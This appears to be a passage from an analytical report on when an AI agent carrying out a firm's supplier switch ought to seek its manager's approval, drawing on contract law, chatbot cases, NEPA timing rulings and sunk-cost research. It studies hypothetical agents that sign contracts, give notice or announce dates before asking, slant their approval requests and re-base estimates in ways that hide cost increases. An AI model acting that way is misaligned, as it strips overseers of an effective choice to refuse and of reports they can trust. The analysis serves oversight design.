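Someone who has read every clause of a contract may still not know what leaving will cost, because part of the cost depends on how others respond to the refusal. A deleted archive stays deleted whoever asks for it, but B might waive its 6,000-euro fee to keep the firm's goodwill, or claim more, and A might take the firm back for free or refuse. Two firms with identical contracts, at the same point after giving notice, can therefore face very different bills. To predict its bill from the present state alone, a firm would have to count A's and B's intentions as part of that state, and it cannot reliably observe them.

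### Whether the agent's signature binds the firm

The law on automated contracts offers little support for the idea that the contract with B isn't binding on the firm because a manager reserved the final decision. If it weren't binding, leaving it should cost the firm nothing.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which calls software of this kind an electronic agent. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* sets out section 14 of the act as enacted there. Under that section, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a salesperson at B. Section 10 of the uniform act lets individuals escape the effects of some errors they make when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. A firm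 whose own agent made the mistake can't use that section and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries may choose to enact. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because it lacked human review. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this. The optional article 8 would prevent the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

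The accompanying guide from UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. A private instruction to the agent therefore gives the firm weak protection, since B has no reason to know that the manager reserved the decision. The agent can easily address this by telling B at the start of negotiations that nothing is binding until the manager confirms it. The firm and B could also agree that only a confirmed message counts as the firm's acceptance.

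The law of agency may lead to the same result. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, which discusses customer-service chatbots, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority covers what a business has allowed its agent to do, and apparent authority covers what the business has led others to believe the agent can do. If the manager introduced the agent to B as the firm's contact for the contract, B could argue that the agent had apparent authority to sign. The analogy is imperfect because UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality.

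It may also be unclear which terms the firm has accepted. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that a user's assent may be spread over the original instructions, the agent's settings, the purchase and the payment. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), from the British solicitors Cripps, explains that an online seller's terms bind a buyer only if the seller drew enough attention to them before the contract was made. If B's cancellation fee appeared only on a page that the agent clicked through, the firm might have an argument against paying it.

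### What courts have decided so far

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case on automated statements. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares and was told that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fares. Because the claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt didn't have to show that the chatbot had made a contract.

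Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* describes a similar result in Germany in May 2026. A beauty company's chatbot wrongly told visitors that its two managing directors were medical specialists. The judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, records that the company's website never made that claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, because the company was responsible for the chatbot and could influence it through instructions and a keyword filter. The court gave permission to appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June.

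DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States, but a 2025 California law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025. According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, a chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus, then promised 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI cannot make legally binding statements of its own, and Sixth Tone reports that the court also found the developer had not authorised the system to speak for the company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service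 Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the court found no evidence that the developer had used the chatbot to convey a promise of compensation, and no reasonable reliance by Liang.

That reasoning would be hard to apply to the supplier plan, because the firm assigned its agent to deal with B. But none of these cases concerned a contract between businesses, so they don't determine whether B could enforce this one.

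Even a contract that a court would set aside can limit the manager's choices. If disputing B's 6,000-euro fee would cost the firm 3,000 euros in unrecoverable legal expenses, paying the fee is cheaper on average unless the firm has a better than 50% chance of winning.

### Withdrawal periods and exit fees

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, without giving a reason. For a service, the period runs from the day of the contract. If the seller didn't inform the buyer of this right, the period can last up to 12 months longer. Consumers who ask for a service to start during the withdrawal period and then withdraw may have to pay for the part they received.

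The firm has no such right, because the directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession. An agent that signed with B assuming the firm could cancel within two weeks would be wrong unless the contract allowed cancellation in that period.

The 14-day period for withdrawing notice to A must also come from a contract. Without such a clause, notice in many legal systems takes effect on receipt and can be reversed only with the recipient's agreement, so the firm would need A's consent from the first day. If A still charged 10,000 euros, refusing would cost 16,500 euros as soon as the agent gave notice, and the manager would have no grace period.

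The firm may also be unable to use the agent to undo the step. Patel's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* describes a preliminary injunction that a US federal court issued in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in March 2026. The court found that a shopping agent may have broken federal hacking law even though its user had authorised it, because the user's permission didn't override the merchant's prohibition. If A prohibited AI agents on its website, a record listing "agent withdraws notice online" as the undo action might be wrong, and a person at the firm would have to withdraw the notice before the deadline.

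B's 6,000-euro exit fee looks more certain, but courts don't enforce every fee. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) that a charge for breaking a contract is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. This rule wouldn't help the firm if the contract gave it a right to leave for 6,000 euros, because leaving wouldn't break the contract.

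If the contract set no fee, the cost would depend on B's losses. If B would have received 12,000 euros over the year and spent 5,000 serving the firm, it loses 7,000 euros. But if B can serve only a limited number of customers and fills the firm's place after six months on the same terms, it loses only 3,500. With the 500 euros for correcting the announcement, refusing after step 4 costs between 4,000 and 7,500 euros, and the manager may not learn the exact figure until months later.

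### What A can charge to take the firm back

After the notice period, A can usually ask whatever it likes. Klein, Crawford and Alchian explained the danger in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost of owning and running the press. Once the owner has installed it, the next best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can then threaten to leave unless the owner accepts little more than $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting than losing the business.

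Economists call this *hold-up*. Klein and colleagues call the 2,000 dollars at risk an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the extra value of an investment in its present use that the other party can capture once the investor is committed. People who foresee the danger can protect themselves with a long-term contract, or one party can buy the other's assets.

The firm's exposure to A depends on the most it would pay to return. If the trial went badly, going ahead loses 10,000 euros. Going back costs 500 for the announcement, 6,000 to leave B, and A's price, r. The manager should therefore refuse the move only if

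500 + 6,000 + r < 10,000

so the decision flips at r = 3,500 euros.

A supplier that knew all these figures would ask for slightly less than 3,500 euros, since it would get nothing if it asked for 10,000. But A doesn't know how badly the trial went. If A learns that the firm has signed with B and wants to return anyway, it may infer that staying with B would be very expensive. If A guesses that the firm would lose 25,000 euros by staying, it will expect the firm to pay up to 18,500.

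The table compares the fixed estimate of 10,000 euros with a range of prices. The probabilities are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the manager knows the price before deciding.

| A's price for return (euros) | Probability if A doesn't know about the contract with B | Probability if A knows | Total cost of refusing (euros) | Manager's decision in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
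| **Fixed estimate: 10,000** | – | – | 16,500 | Approve |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8,500 | Refuse, saving 1,500 |
| 8,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 14,500 | Approve |
| 12,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 18,500 | Approve |
| 18,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 24,500 | Approve |

If A doesn't know about the contract, A's average price is 10,000 euros, the same as the fixed estimate. But the value of asking on day 15 rises from 0 to 0.4 × 0.2 × 1,500 = 120 euros, because the manager can accept a low price and turn down a high one. If A knows about it, A's average price rises to 13,300 euros and the value of asking falls to 30 euros.

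The gain disappears if the manager has to answer before hearing from A. The average cost of refusing is then at least 16,500 euros, so the manager approves. The agent should therefore try to get a price from A before it asks for approval, but the enquiry may reveal that the move has gone wrong. It would be better to settle the price before giving notice, while A still hopes to keep the customer. If A agreed in advance to restore the contract for 3,000 euros, refusing on day 15 would cost 9,500 euros and would still be effective, though only just.

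Competition and reputation may also keep A's price down. The firm could turn to a third supplier, although that supplier wouldn't have the history held at A, and A may not want other customers to hear that it exploits those who return. But A may have given the firm's place to another customer and be unable to take the firm back at any price. The table leaves out this possibility.

The price at which the decision changes also depends on B. If B waives half its fee, the manager can pay A up to 6,500 euros. If the agent's signature does not bind the firm, the limit is 9,500. In that second case, refusal would be worth choosing if A charged 8,000 but slightly too expensive if A charged 10,000. A firm that estimates the two costs separately could miss this, because whether a saving from B changes the decision depends on what A charges.

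### People who relied on the plan without a contract

The 500 euros for correcting the announcement covers only what the firm spends. Staff may already have arranged their holidays around the moving date, and outsiders may have made plans too. Suppose the agent told a data-migration company, C, when the move would happen. C has no contract with the firm, but it kept those weeks free and turned down a job that would have earned it 3,000 euros.

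C may still have a claim. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a grocery chain had encouraged Joseph Hoffman to sell his bakery and a small store in preparation for a franchise, then asked for more money than it had said he would need. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the chain liable even though the parties had never made a contract. It based damages on what Hoffman had lost by relying on the promise and excluded the profits he might have made.

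English law is narrower, in that someone who relied on a promise can usually use that reliance to defend against a claim but not to bring one. So the cost of refusing can depend on which country's law applies and on what C can prove about the job it turned down.

If C has a 30% chance of recovering its 3,000 euros, the firm should add 900 euros to its expected cost of refusing, before legal expenses. The total harm is 3,000 euros whether C wins or loses, because a court decides only who bears the loss.

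The agent could reduce the loss by describing the date as provisional. C would find it harder to claim that it had reasonably relied on a firm date, and might also take the other job. The drawback is that C may then be unavailable if the manager approves the move. Staff may be able to start planning around a provisional date without paying for anything they can't cancel.

### Whether other people's losses count as foreclosure

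Compensation for the firm can hide these losses completely. UNCITRAL's guide notes that the Model Law doesn't affect any claim a user may have against the company that provides an automated system. Suppose the provider accepts that the agent exceeded its instructions and reimburses the firm for B's fee and the correction. Refusing on day 10 after notice then costs the firm nothing, apart from any claim by C. C has still lost 3,000 euros, and if ten employees have each lost 200 euros on bookings, other people's losses total 5,000 euros.

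Without the reimbursement, these losses could change the decision. Leaving aside possible claims, refusing on day 10 costs the firm 6,500 euros and other people 5,000, a total of 11,500, while the bad move costs the firm 10,000. A manager who considers only the firm should refuse, but one who gives everyone's losses equal weight should approve, if the move itself harms nobody outside the firm. Approving becomes the better choice once the manager values a euro lost by someone else at more than 70 cents.

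There is a serious case for leaving such losses out of an estimate of foreclosure. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that people who lead others to rely on an assurance can owe them something even without a legal contract or a social practice of promising. On this view, a manager who approves the move to avoid harming C is responding to a good reason, as is someone who keeps an inconvenient appointment. Calling C's loss a distortion would suggest that the manager would choose more freely by ignoring it.

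This objection is right about how the manager should decide on day 10, but it doesn't justify the agent's timing. C's loss is a reason to approve only because the agent gave C a date before asking the manager. After the trial, the manager could have refused without harming C. If the estimate left out every loss that gives the manager a good reason to approve, an agent could make a bad plan harder to refuse by telling more people about it, without changing the estimate. Public agencies create a similar problem when they sign agreements before a review.

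The estimate should list other people's losses separately from the firm's costs, so that the manager can decide how much weight to give them and the firm can see which ones arose because the agent acted before asking. Losses from the manager's own assurances also belong in the decision, but they aren't foreclosure caused by the agent. The manager also needs to know whom the bad move would harm if it went ahead, since the employees who would lose 200 euros on bookings if the move were cancelled may be the ones who would otherwise spend the next year working with an unreliable supplier.

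## Evidence from public projects reviewed after commitments had been made

Governments often commit to a project before the body with the authority to approve it has finished its review. Inquiries and courts have traced several of these projects step by step, and their findings are the longest record of people judging whether a review came too late.

### The real decision and the formal one

Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance*, studied two Dutch railways that cost far more than planned. They distinguish parliament's formal decision to build from the real decision, which comes when nobody can reverse the project in practice and may come years earlier. They define *lock-in* as over-commitment to an inefficient project before the formal decision, or to inefficient details of it afterwards.

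They look for four indicators of lock-in. The examples in the table come from the Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight railway between the port of Rotterdam and the German network.

| Indicator | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | People go on because of the time or money already spent | The Cabinet pressed parliament not to lose time by postponing the decision |
| Need for justification | Support survives contrary evidence because politicians want to save face | The Cabinet kept to the plan although it had not met its environmental objectives |
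| Escalating commitment | Early agreements, strategic behaviour, political motives or too much focus on one outcome | The government made an agreement with Germany about connecting the two networks |
| Inflexibility and closed alternatives | Decision-makers don't reopen earlier choices or study other options | Nobody fully studied whether inland shipping could carry more freight |

The Betuweroute entered a national transport plan in 1990, but only as an indication. In 1992 the Cabinet started a formal planning procedure for the line while still commissioning research into whether the country needed it. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that this made the project harder to reverse, as the Cabinet had intended. The lower house approved the line in 1994, and the formal decision to build followed in 1996.

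Cantarelli and colleagues place the real decision in 1992. They give the same two dates for HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed line from Amsterdam to Brussels and Paris. The table's two estimates for each railway are calculated from its final cost and the published overruns.

| | Betuweroute | HSL-South |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the real decision, 1992 (billion euros) | 2.83 | 1.42 |
| Estimate at the formal decision, 1996 (billion euros) | 4.14 | 3.41 |
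| Final cost (billion euros) | 4.66 | 7.17 |
| Overrun measured from 1992 | 64.6% | 403.67% |
| Overrun measured from 1996 | 12.7% | 110% |

The cost estimate for HSL-South more than doubled between the two dates, rising by about 2 billion euros. Measuring the overrun from 1996 leaves out that increase. An agent that updates its estimate just before asking for approval would hide an increase in the same way. A firm can prevent this by keeping a record of the estimate at each commitment.

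These figures don't prove that lock-in made either railway more expensive. Estimates often rise as plans become more detailed, so an earlier starting point would usually give a larger overrun even without lock-in. Cantarelli and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the gap between the two decisions remains to be proven, and recommend interviewing decision-makers to establish the dates. Their own dates are uncertain in places. They write in one passage that the planning procedure for HSL-South started in 1986, but in another they treat its start in 1992 as the point of no return.

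They also write that withdrawing from the Betuweroute was no longer an option after 1992, but later write that it was still possible after the formal decision because construction had not begun. Both statements can be true if the first is about politics and the second about law and engineering. Neither establishes whether parliament could still refuse effectively. To determine that, someone would have to estimate what cancelling the line would have cost in 1993 or 1996 and compare it with the loss from building a bad one.

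### How the politicians saw it

In a study published in 2021, researchers asked Dutch politicians who had been in office at the time of the Betuweroute decision how they saw it. Of the 154 invited, 15 took part. Each arranged 20 statements on a scale from "disagree most" to "agree most", and the researchers looked for people who had arranged them in similar ways.

Participants held four points of view. One group thought the alternatives had never had a fair chance. A second thought the alternatives were worse and the evidence for the line was good enough. A third thought the economic and environmental case was weak, but agreed that the investment had become too large to abandon. The fourth saw the line as a prestige project whose usefulness nobody had examined properly. Most participants denied that they had continued the project to justify their earlier decisions.

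The researchers conclude that politicians often fail to recognise lock-in, especially if they support the project. This is plausible, but the researchers assume that lock-in had occurred, so they treat anyone who disagreed as having missed it. Those who disagreed may have been right that the alternatives were worse. The participants were also looking back on a finished railway, so their answers are weak evidence of what they believed in 1992.

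A reviewer's sense of being free to refuse is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate. A manager who likes the move to B may not notice that refusing has become too expensive, because they never consider refusing.

### What US courts look for

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement. If the agency is unsure whether they are, it can write a shorter environmental assessment, which may end in a finding of no significant impact. The act doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option, so a review can affect the agency's decision only while the agency is still able and willing to change it.

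For this reason, courts have required agencies to finish the review before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". An early and influential case concerned breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), a federal appeals court required the commission to review its whole development programme, although the environmental effects might be a decade away. The opinion, printed in the Federal Reporter, describes a dilemma. A statement written too early contains little information, and one written too late can't influence the decision. The court told agencies to weigh four questions:

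- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much is already known about its effects and about the alternatives?
- How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and ruling out options as it advances?
- How severe would the environmental effects be?

These questions cover much of what determines the value of asking in the supplier plan. The court also suggested that agencies check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether it was time for a statement, and give reasons if they decided to wait. An agent could likewise check before each step whether it was time to ask, and record its reasons if it decided to wait.

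Money spent on research can rule out options before anyone builds anything. According to an earlier page of the opinion in the Federal Reporter, research budgets determine which energy technologies will be available 10, 20 or 30 years later. If a country develops only one technology, that one will look best when the need arises. Similarly, if the agent spends its whole budget on a trial with B, the manager will have good information about B and none about a third supplier.

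One weakness of the commitment test is that it can turn into a search for the last permissible moment. ELR's *Federal Court Caps OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sale* (2011), an article about offshore drilling, objects that looking for a point of no return seems to conflict with the act's requirement for review at the earliest practicable stage. The supplier plan supports this objection. The manager can still refuse effectively on the fourteenth day after notice, but asking is worth only 1,400 euros by then, compared with 4,000 just after the trial.

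### Keeping the power to say no

Review can sometimes wait if the agency keeps enough control. The Forest Service approved oil and gas leases in national forests in Idaho and Wyoming without an impact statement. On about 80% of the land, leaseholders could not occupy the surface without the service's specific approval. On the remaining land, about 28,000 acres, the government could set conditions for drilling but could not forbid it.

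In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (D.C. Circuit, 1983), the government argued that few leases ever led to drilling and that it would review each site when a company submitted a plan. The court held that this review would come too late for the 28,000 acres, because the leases themselves committed the government to allowing some roads and drilling. The government had to either write the impact statement before leasing or keep the power to stop all activity until the site review and to refuse any plan with unacceptable effects.

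A useful test for an approval request is whether the manager can still call off the move. A manager who can change the moving date or the length of the contract, but can't call off the move, has only the kind of control that the government had over those 28,000 acres. An agent could pass the test by signing a contract that takes effect only if the manager approves.

### The Makah whaling agreements

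The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned an agency that promised its support before reviewing the consequences. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, have a 1,500-year tradition of hunting whales, and an 1855 treaty protects their right to hunt them. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. The gray whale later recovered, and the government removed it from the endangered species list in 1994. The tribe then asked the government to help it obtain a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission.

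| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | An official at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tells colleagues that the agencies have agreed to support the tribe |
| 22 March 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement to propose a quota and help manage the hunt |
| June 1996 | The US proposes a quota, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| June 1997 | A lawyer for two campaign groups complains that nobody has reviewed the environmental effects |
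| 22 August 1997 | NOAA circulates a draft assessment |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a second agreement, which keeps the hunt to the open ocean |
| 17 October 1997 | NOAA issues the final assessment and finds no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The commission holds its annual meeting, where members approve a joint quota for the Makah and a Siberian people, the Chukotka |
| 6 April 1998 | NOAA announces that the Makah may hunt under the quota |

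Congressman Jack Metcalf and members of the campaign groups sued on the day of the final assessment. They lost in the district court but won on appeal in June 2000 by two votes to one.

The majority held that NOAA had committed itself in March 1996, well over a year before it began the assessment. If the assessment had found a significant effect, NOAA might have had to break its contract. The judges pointed out that NOAA could have avoided this by making its commitment conditional on the result of the assessment. NOAA's withdrawal of the proposal in June 1996 didn't count in its favour, because it had withdrawn for lack of votes and with the tribe's consent, not to reconsider the environmental effects.

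The majority also thought the commitment had very probably slanted the assessment. They cited NOAA's warning in the assessment that any appearance of withdrawing support would probably cause a difficult dispute between the tribe and the United States. The court ordered NOAA to set aside its finding, suspend the agreement and start again. It considered requiring a full impact statement because it doubted whether an agency that had already promised its support could take a fresh look. It required only a new assessment, but put the burden on NOAA to show that it had prepared this one objectively.

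Judge Kleinfeld, who dissented, accepted the legal test but thought NOAA had met it. The agreement did not entitle anyone to kill a whale. The commission first had to grant a quota, which was unlikely in 1996, and NOAA then had to issue regulations. The second agreement no longer obliged NOAA to adopt those regulations. If NOAA had changed its mind, the tribe could not have forced it to perform the contract, and Kleinfeld found it hard to imagine a court awarding damages. He thought it premature to review a hunt that might never be possible.

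Kleinfeld also objected that the majority had identified no error in the assessment. He argued that agencies always prefer some outcome before they write an assessment, and that if courts punish them for recording this preference, they will stop recording it. He thought assessments rarely change an agency's mind and are useful mainly because they give Congress, campaigners and the public the facts they need to oppose a decision.

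Kleinfeld has the better argument about the cost of refusing. He worked out what still had to happen between the agreement and the killing of the first whale, and what stopping would have cost NOAA. The majority relied on a breach of contract without asking what the breach would cost. But they were also concerned that NOAA was reviewing its own promise, and a low cost of stopping doesn't resolve that concern. The people who wrote the assessment knew which answer would embarrass their agency. No measure of reachability, human power or cost would detect that pressure, because all of these measures are calculated with the reviewer's judgement taken as given.

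In the supplier plan, the manager decides but the agent writes the request, so an agent that has already signed with B might slant it, even if the manager has no stake in the contract. Kleinfeld's remedy was to read the document for errors and omissions. A firm could go further and ask someone who doesn't know which steps the agent has taken to write a second summary of the trial results.

### A causeway that could be removed

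Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, which is uninhabited and covers 940 acres, and a causeway to connect it to the mainland. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the impact statement exaggerated the need for the terminal and neglected less harmful options. It asked a district court to stop the work until the case was decided. The court refused, mainly because Maine could remove the causeway later and largely restore the site.

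In the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Judge Breyer explained that as work on a project advances, agencies, suppliers, workers and local officials become more attached to it and less willing to pay for a change of direction. New businesses on the island might campaign to keep the causeway. Because a court applying NEPA can normally order only a new review, not a different decision, the new document may come too late to change anything. Breyer described the harm as an added risk to the environment from an uninformed choice, not just a breach of procedure.

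The First Circuit sent the case back for the district court to weigh this risk against the others, without saying that every late review justifies stopping a project. According to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the district court then granted the order it had previously refused.

The district court's first decision resembles an undo record that lists "remove the causeway" and a price. Even if that entry is accurate, it may understate how hard it would be to refuse, because it leaves out the people who come to depend on the causeway while it stands. In the supplier plan, staff who have spent three months building new reports in B's system may oppose going back to A, even if the firm can technically do it in a day. The record should therefore include who will have started using the result by the time the manager answers.

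### The law in 2026

The act is still in force, but the regulations that many of these decisions cited are not. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued them in 1978 under an order from President Carter. They required agencies to begin their reviews at the earliest possible time. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew the regulations from 11 April 2025, and its second document of the same title (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. The council reasoned that it lacks authority to bind other agencies without such an order. The law firm Pillsbury notes that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework for reviews.

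This weakens the commitment test without removing it. In the whaling case, the Ninth Circuit derived the test from the regulations, but in the leasing case, the D.C. Circuit relied more on the purpose of the act itself, which is still in force.

The Supreme Court has also told judges to interfere less. According to ELR's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the court ruled 8–0 that a lower court had not deferred enough to the agency that approved an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin. The agency didn't have to study the effects of separate projects at either end of the supply chain. Because the case concerned the scope of a review rather than its timing, it did not overturn the commitment test.

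It may still affect what happens after a late review. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out that a court that sends a review back to an agency doesn't always have to cancel the approval in the meantime. If work continues while the agency writes a better review, commitments keep growing, which is the risk Breyer described.

### When going on is the right decision

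Continuing a half-finished project can be the right decision. The majority in *Metcalf* cited *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), in which the Forest Service wanted to build a logging road before reviewing the timber sales. Suppose the road costs $3 million, the timber is worth $7 million, and cutting it costs $5 million, including the environmental harm. The whole plan loses $1 million, so a reviewer should reject it at the start. Once the road is built, cutting the timber gains $2 million, so the same reviewer should approve the cutting.

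In general, a reviewer does better to finish a project if

v − r > −c

Here v is the value of the finished project, r is the remaining cost of finishing it, and c is the cost of stopping. The amount already spent is not in the formula and matters only if it reduced r, as the road did, or raised c.

A reviewer may also be swayed by past effort itself, which psychologists call the *sunk-cost effect*. A test for this effect would hold v, r and c fixed and change only the amount already spent. If the decision changes, past spending has influenced it. The Dutch cases don't allow this comparison, because time, money, agreements and political reputations built up together. Breyer's opinion also combines two explanations, the expense of undoing work and an instinct against tearing things down.

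If the remaining cost really is small, the only remedy is to ask the person earlier. If past effort is distorting the decision, the firm can also leave that effort out of the request or give the decision to someone who had no part in the plan.

Even a moderate sunk-cost effect can cancel the value of a review. Suppose the firm has spent 8,000 euros preparing the move, which it can't recover, and the manager treats half of that as an extra loss from refusing. After the trial, refusing a bad move saves 10,000 euros, so the manager still refuses. After the agent has signed with B, refusing saves only 3,500 euros, less than the imagined loss of 4,000. The manager therefore approves the bad move, and the value of the review falls from 1,400 euros to 0.

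### Experiments on sunk costs

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an aircraft company. A competitor had just begun selling a better plane of the same kind, so buyers would probably not want the company's. When the company had already spent 9 million dollars on its plane and needed 1 million more to finish it, 41 of 48 people (85%) chose to spend the last million. When it had spent nothing on the plane and an employee suggested using the last million to develop one, only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

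The same researchers also tested real behaviour by giving randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, buyers who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. In the second half there was no clear difference, so the effect faded within months.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied how responsibility for an earlier choice affects later spending. Business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen one part themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about 13 million of the next 20 million dollars, while students who learned that somebody else's choice had done badly gave it about 9 million.

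Later results are mixed. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated a simpler question with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated how likely they would be to go to a football game on a freezing day if they had paid for the ticket or received it free. Imagining that they had paid raised the ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who imagined paying would give a higher rating than one who imagined a free ticket about 58% of the time. This effect was far smaller than the one in the aircraft question.

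Staw's result has been harder to reproduce. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek's *Escalation Bias* (1993) found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 participants. Studies with real money have often found little too. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues had people search for treasure on virtual islands, and found that what people had paid to reach an island had only small and inconsistent effects. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water disinfectant to households in Zambia and gave some a surprise discount. Paying more did not make households more likely to use it.

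These results don't support a fixed correction for sunk costs, such as the 50% in the example above. They come mostly from small purchases and imaginary companies, and none of the participants was approving a plan that software had partly carried out. A firm that wants a figure for its own managers would have to measure it by varying the timing of requests.

### From agencies to agents

Public agencies usually review their own projects, so the people deciding a project's future have often defended it for years. The manager in the supplier plan has not done the work, and the agent's labour costs little, so past effort may influence the manager less. This difference shrinks if the manager chose the agent, wrote its instructions and told the board that the move was under way.

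An AI agent can also carry out a plan much faster than a government can build a railway. The Betuweroute took 17 years from its first appearance in a national plan to its opening, which gave critics time to object and an inquiry something to study. An agent can announce a date, sign a contract and give notice within a minute. Few people will have grown attached to the result by then, but nobody will have had time to object. The check of whether a review is due therefore has to come before each commitment, because a yearly check would be useless.

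An agent's log records when it took each step, whereas researchers had to infer the real decision on the Dutch railways from policy documents and could not date it with certainty. A firm with a log and a list of prices can calculate the last moment when a refusal would have been effective and compare it with when the agent asked. It can do this for every plan, including those that nobody complained about, and so work out how often the agent asked too late. That rate can't be calculated from the court cases, because they include only the projects that somebody had the money and the motive to challenge.

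Finally, the court in *Metcalf* could suspend NOAA's agreement and order a new review, but a manager who finds on day 15 that the request came too late cannot suspend the contract with B or bring back the free withdrawal period.

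## Testing the estimate and setting a limit

If a firm works out its last effective refusal from a log and a list of prices, the result depends on those prices being right. Refusing on day 10 after notice makes sense because going back to A is predicted to cost 6,500 euros, while the bad move would lose 10,000. If the real cost is more than about 54% above the prediction, refusing is a mistake. Just after the announcement, the predicted cost of going back is only 500 euros, and the real cost could be nearly 20 times higher without changing the manager's decision. The firm should therefore first test the predictions closest to the point where the decision would change.

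### Rehearsing the undo steps

For steps that stay inside the firm's own systems, the firm can have the agent carry them out on a copy of those systems, undo them, and compare the time and cost with the prediction.

After an undo, the tester has to check that the agent's change is gone and that other people's later work has survived. An undo can fail both checks, as it did in one of Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests, where someone else had committed a change after the agent. The usual undo command removed that person's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A guarded version first checked for commits made after the agent's and stopped when it found one.

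A few successful rehearsals prove little, because even if 30 out of 30 work, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. An agent's skill at its main task is also weak evidence that it can clean up. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 business workflows and 36 faults, therefore scores recovery separately from task success. Its scenarios begin with a fault, so a firm would have to add scenarios in which every step worked but the manager said no.

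A copy of the firm's systems can't show how A or B would respond. For steps that involve A or B, the firm could try a small real case, such as giving notice on a minor service and withdrawing the notice the next day.

### Following up refusals

When a manager refuses, the firm can record the predicted cost, the actual bills, and what had been restored 90 days later. The firm needs to collect this data itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyses 695 incidents, found that public incident records leave out fields an evaluator would need. It also found that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a system is set up as well as on the model. Another firm's results with the same model may therefore be a poor guide.

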